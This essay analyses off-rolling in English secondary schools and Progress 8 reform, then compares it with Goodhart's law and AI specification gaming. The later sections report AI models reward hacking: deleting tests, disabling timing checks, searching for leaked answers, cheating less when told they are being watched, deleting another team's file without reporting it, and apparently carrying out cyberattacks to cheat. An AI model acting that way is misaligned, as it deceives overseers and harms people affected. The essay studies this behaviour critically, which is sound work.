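Emigration is the hardest practical problem. The pupils Datalab could not trace include emigrants, and its calculation on Year 7 starters assumed that pupils without recorded results had achieved nothing. Under that assumption, a child doing well at a school abroad would count as a total failure. The Department for Education already lets schools ask to leave out pupils who have left England for good before the exams, and it could do the same for earlier leavers. But someone would have to check these requests, because a school would gain by reporting a pupil as an emigrant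 when the family had only switched to home education.

A second difficulty is that some schools lose pupils for reasons they don't control, because families in the area move often or a nearby college or technical school admits pupils at 14. FFT Education Datalab suggests taking this context into account, as its researchers would with exam results. But such an adjustment, like Ofsted's model of expected leavers, could excuse off-rolling that is common among similar schools.

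Reweighting would hold each school accountable for a pupil's results in proportion to the time it taught them, which is arguably fairer than assigning the whole result to the school that has the pupil on census day. Schools can also object to answering for pupils they no longer teach, since a former school cannot help a pupil revise. But the former school influenced what the pupil knew on leaving, and it may have contributed to the departure.

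The remaining objection is that schools would try to remove pupils earlier. Datalab acknowledges this, and the calculation above supports it. A school has less reason to remove a pupil in Year 7 than in Year 11, though, because it knows much less about how the child will do in exams four years later. It would also lose most of the funding that the pupil would have brought. Both should limit early removals, but nobody has tested by how much.

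### Policy in 2025 and 2026

The government has not adopted any of Datalab's options. In its February 2026 consultation, the Department for Education proposed new rules on which subjects fill the eight slots of Progress 8, but no change to which pupils count. The planned tables include separate results for "non-mobile" pupils, meaning those who stayed, so they can show how much new arrivals affect a school's results but not how much leavers would have affected them.

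The Department suggested an extra "best-fit" measure for pupils with low results at age 11, which could still reduce the reward for losing some of them. The calculation would start with maths, at least one English GCSE and the pupil's best other subject, and compare the points with the average for pupils with the same starting point. It would then add the pupil's other subjects one at a time, up to eight in all, and keep the most favourable comparison. In the Department's example, a pupil who fills seven slots has an Attainment 8 score of 24.5, so almost any school would raise its Attainment 8 average by losing them. On the best-fit measure, the same pupil scores 4.64 points above the average for similar pupils over five subjects, so the school might well want to keep them.

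The protection is only partial. Because each pupil contributes their most favourable comparison, the typical score will be above zero, and a school could still raise its figure by losing low attainers who score below that. The Department also asked whether to publish the measure or show it only to schools, but a private figure would do little to offset the incentive created by the public ones.

In June 2026, new guidance from the Department made managed moves harder to use as a route off the roll, because oversubscribed schools should no longer put them ahead of children on their waiting lists. Lucas (2026), in *Managed moves could be 'consigned to the history books'*, reported warnings that struggling schools might have to take more pupils at risk of permanent exclusion, since they are the ones with spare places. The guidance affects where such pupils can go, but their results still count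 only for the school where they end up. If a managed move falls through, the first school may exclude the pupil or press the family to educate the child at home. This would be hard to detect from official statistics, because the government does not collect data on managed moves.

The Department had promised a decision on Progress 8 for the summer of 2026, but *Delay to Progress 8 reforms could hinder GCSE choices* (Booth, 2026) reported on 1 October that schools were still waiting. On 30 November ministers announced further changes to the secondary league tables and a draft national curriculum, according to *Curriculum and assessment reforms* (Schools Week, 2026). The argument that followed was about subjects. *DfE to 'carefully monitor' progress 8 reforms, minister says* (Kenney, 2026) reported fears that the humanities would take a "significant hit", and the schools minister, Georgia Gould,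 promised to make sure that pupils could still study a broad curriculum. The later design of Progress 8 was open to consultation again, so the Department could still decide to count leavers.

According to *There are many ways to shift the dial on school competition* (Whittaker, 2026), the Department also plans to close the website on which parents compare schools' performance. This could weaken the incentive to off-roll without changing the counting rule, if fewer parents then chose schools by their exam averages. But inspectors would still have the figures, and newspapers could compile their own tables from any the Department still published.

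The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, which the government introduced in December 2024, provided for compulsory local authority registers of children not in school. Complete registers would help the Department distinguish children learning at home from those who have emigrated, and reweighting that used this distinction would be much fairer to schools. However, a register entry cannot establish whether a family left school willingly, and it does not count a child's results towards the school the child left.

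## How well the case fits Goodhart's law and specification gaming in AI

Goodhart's law covers several kinds of failure, and off-rolling is an example of only some of them. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four ways that pursuing a measure can break its link with the goal behind it. They call whoever chooses the measure the "regulator", which for league tables is the government.

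- Regressional: whatever scores highest has usually had some luck or measurement error in its favour, so it is probably not as good as its score.
- Extremal: selecting for high scores leads into unusual conditions, where the measure no longer tracks the goal as it did before.
- Causal: the regulator intervenes in a way that changes the connection between the measure and the goal.
- Adversarial: an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the measure to stop tracking the goal.

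The regressional variety of Goodhart's law affects league tables whether or not schools remove pupils, since a top-ranked school has probably had a lucky year as well as good teaching. The extremal variety fits slightly better, because exam averages may compare schools reasonably well when nearly all pupils stay, but much less well at the few schools whose results drop sharply under reweighting. However, neither variety involves a school deliberately removing pupils.

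The effect of removing pupils on a school's figures fits the causal variety of Goodhart's law. The government wants pupils to learn more and treats higher average results as a sign that they have. Removing weak pupils raises the average without anyone learning more. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which alters the measure without improving learning.

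They add that the example belongs under the causal heading only if the teacher is the regulator, and that it is a different case if someone else judges the teacher by those grades. Head teachers are in the second position, because the Department for Education chooses the measure and schools respond to it for their own ends, such as attracting pupils and satisfying inspectors. Off-rolling is therefore adversarial, and it works through a causal mechanism.

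Manheim and Garrabrant call this combination a "normal cobra effect", after a story, possibly untrue, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them. The regulator attaches an incentive to a measure, and an agent then changes another cause of the measure that the regulator overlooked or assumed to be constant. In off-rolling, this other cause is who is in the year group on census day. The Department partly allows for this by adding some pupils back, but it mostly bases the published average on the January roll.

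The case fits Goodhart's law less well in the size of the effect. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between measure and goal, but that relationship has not collapsed for Progress 8. Reweighting barely changed the score at most schools, and even the larger changes may reflect pupils who moved for reasons other than off-rolling. The measure has become unreliable at a minority of schools, and nobody knows how much of that is due to off-rolling.

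Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell drew from the study of social indicators, holds that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the social process it is supposed to monitor. It doesn't require a collapse. Manheim and Garrabrant link it most closely to the adversarial variety of Goodhart's law. The second half of the law fits off-rolling particularly well, because the practice changes children's schooling as well as a school's figures. Similarly, when employment offices rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the easiest clients, which researchers call "creaming".

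### Specification gaming

AI researchers call a similar problem specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted an AI system to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The system turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking anything.

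Off-rolling has the same structure as specification gaming in AI. The literal objective is a high average exam result among the pupils on the January roll, and the intended outcome is that pupils learn more. A school can change who is on the roll and so raise the average without pupils learning more.

Writers on AI often use schools to explain Goodhart's law and specification gaming, but they usually cite league tables in general or teaching to the test rather than off-rolling. Krakovna and colleagues describe a pupil who copies another's homework, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking skills. In both examples, a pupil's score becomes a worse guide to what the pupil knows. Off-rolling differs because it can make a school's average misleading even when every pupil's score is accurate.

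The closest AI counterpart is a coding model that deletes tests. Developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward usually depends on whether the model's code passes a set of automated tests. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, lists deleting tests among the known ways to earn the reward without solving the problem. Deleting the tests that its code fails raises the model's pass rate for the same reason that removing pupils who would have failed raises a school's.

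The best-documented cases involve tampering with the scoring, as in METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. o3's program found the correct answer that the scoring system had already worked out and returned it. It also disabled part of the timing check, so it appeared to run almost instantly. Researchers call this reward hacking, a term that overlaps heavily with specification gaming. METR detected it in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 eventually did it in every run of one of them.

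METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder. Schools can also read how they are scored, because the Department for Education publishes detailed counting rules.

Newer models still cheat, though at very different rates. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to find a hidden code in a simulated computer system without breaking set limits. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model sometimes tried to cheat. The rates for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic ranged from 7.8% to 14.1% over 475 runs per model, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published a wider range, from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini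 3.8 Flash, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026).

### Whether the agent knows better

Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a badly specified objective, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. A school can't blame the counting rule alone, however, because its head teacher knows what exam results are for. Unofficial exclusion is illegal, so it is closer to what AISI calls cheating, which includes any shortcut the rules explicitly forbid. Persuading a parent to sign a withdrawal letter is closer to specification gaming in the original sense, because the paperwork may be in order.

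Early AI systems had no comparable knowledge. One played a boat-racing game by circling endlessly to hit the same targets, and METR notes that it had no general understanding of how people meant the game to be played. Current models often do understand what the user intends. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast program followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, o3 reliably judged that its shortcuts were what the user wanted.

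AISI found a similar mixture in 2026. Models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules. In some runs, a model considered in its written reasoning whether a step would be cheating, then took it anyway. So models can use a shortcut they recognise as unwanted, but they don't always recognise it as such. A model's later explanation is also poor evidence of how it reached its decision.

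Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's figures for one task, on which o3 planned to cheat in 80% of runs both with the original instructions and with "Please do not cheat" added. When the instructions asked it to use only the methods the designer intended, the rate was 95%, but METR ran each version only 20 times, so the increase could be chance. By contrast, METR knows of only one person who cheated in this way on its tasks, even though people were paid for high scores. People also had simpler ways to cheat, however, such as starting the clock late.

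More recent models may cheat less when they expect to be watched. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that offered a tempting shortcut. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the researcher added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment in a single environment. If the result holds up, a low cheating rate in a test may be poor evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use, just as a clean inspection report is poor evidence about a school that was expecting inspectors.

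### Incentives and training

The analogy is weakest on how the behaviour arises. Somebody at the school has to decide to off-roll a pupil, and that person also has to consider the law, the school's funding and the child. Most schools appear not to exploit the rule, and those that remove pupils often have other motives.

Reinforcement learning needs no such decision because, as Gui explains, training reinforces a trick that satisfies the reward just as it would a real solution. *SpecBench* (2026) cites an experiment by the researcher Kunvar Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Thaman compared two closely related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so other differences between them could account for part of the increase. Developers can also train models to follow instructions honestly, which is the nearest equivalent to professional norms.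 AISI thinks such training helps explain why cheating did not simply rise with capability.

A habit learned in training can persist where it isn't rewarded. METR notes that o3 received no reward for its scores in the evaluation. Gui removed the later versions of the software that would have revealed the answers, blocked internet access, and then ran coding models three times on each of 20 difficult tasks. Nearly every model still looked for the answers, and some searched the whole disk. Gui's explanation is that the models had learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers.

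Schools seem to respond more directly to the reward itself. Unexplained exits fall once the January census has passed, though this could have other causes. Gui also found that attempts were concentrated on the hardest tasks. The equivalent would be more off-rolling at struggling schools. Teachers expected this, but the national data on unexplained exits do not clearly show it.

### Who gets hurt

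Off-rolling differs from deleting a software test because it harms the pupils who are removed. A pupil who is pushed out loses a school place, perhaps months before GCSEs, and the family may lose the chance to have an exclusion reviewed. Hardly any of the pupils who dropped out of the 2017 results but probably stayed in England did well in their GCSEs. Many might have done badly anyway, but leaving school is unlikely to have helped.

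METR considered the cheating it saw in 2025 "relatively benign (if annoying)". Later cases have been less benign. Faisal reports that in one of Gray Swan's tests, an agent told to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and filed no report. According to Rogero, OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks in July 2026 on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and on several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests.

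Off-rolling harms pupils, whose education the league tables were meant to improve. Correcting a school's score afterwards would make the tables more accurate, but it would not replace the teaching those pupils missed.

### Closing one loophole

In both schools and AI, blocking one form of gaming can lead to another. The exclusion penalty of 2000 did not apply to coerced withdrawals, and under reweighting, schools would still keep most of the gain from removing pupils at the end of Year 7. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested increasingly strict warnings on 22 AI models across 23 cybersecurity tasks. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the system that ran the test. The warnings were still worthwhile, as reweighting would be, because they prevented much more cheating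 than they displaced.

METR warns that if developers penalise a model each time a monitor detects cheating, training may also reward cheating that the monitor misses. Inspection creates a similar risk in schools, because it makes withdrawal letters from parents more useful for hiding off-rolling. METR suggests using the monitor to find the flaw and then repairing the scoring, and reweighting is a repair of this kind for schools.

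In "inoculation prompting", a remedy for specification gaming in AI, developers tell a model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable, so that it does not learn to cheat against instructions. Rogero reports that this limits the spread of other bad behaviour, though it has gaps and nobody fully understands why it works. The remedy has no sensible equivalent in schools, because telling head teachers that off-rolling was acceptable would produce more of it.

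AI developers can also test a fix more easily than the Department for Education can, because they can change the scoring, retrain the model and see what it does. The department can recalculate past results under a new counting rule, as Datalab did, but those results come from schools that were responding to the old rule.
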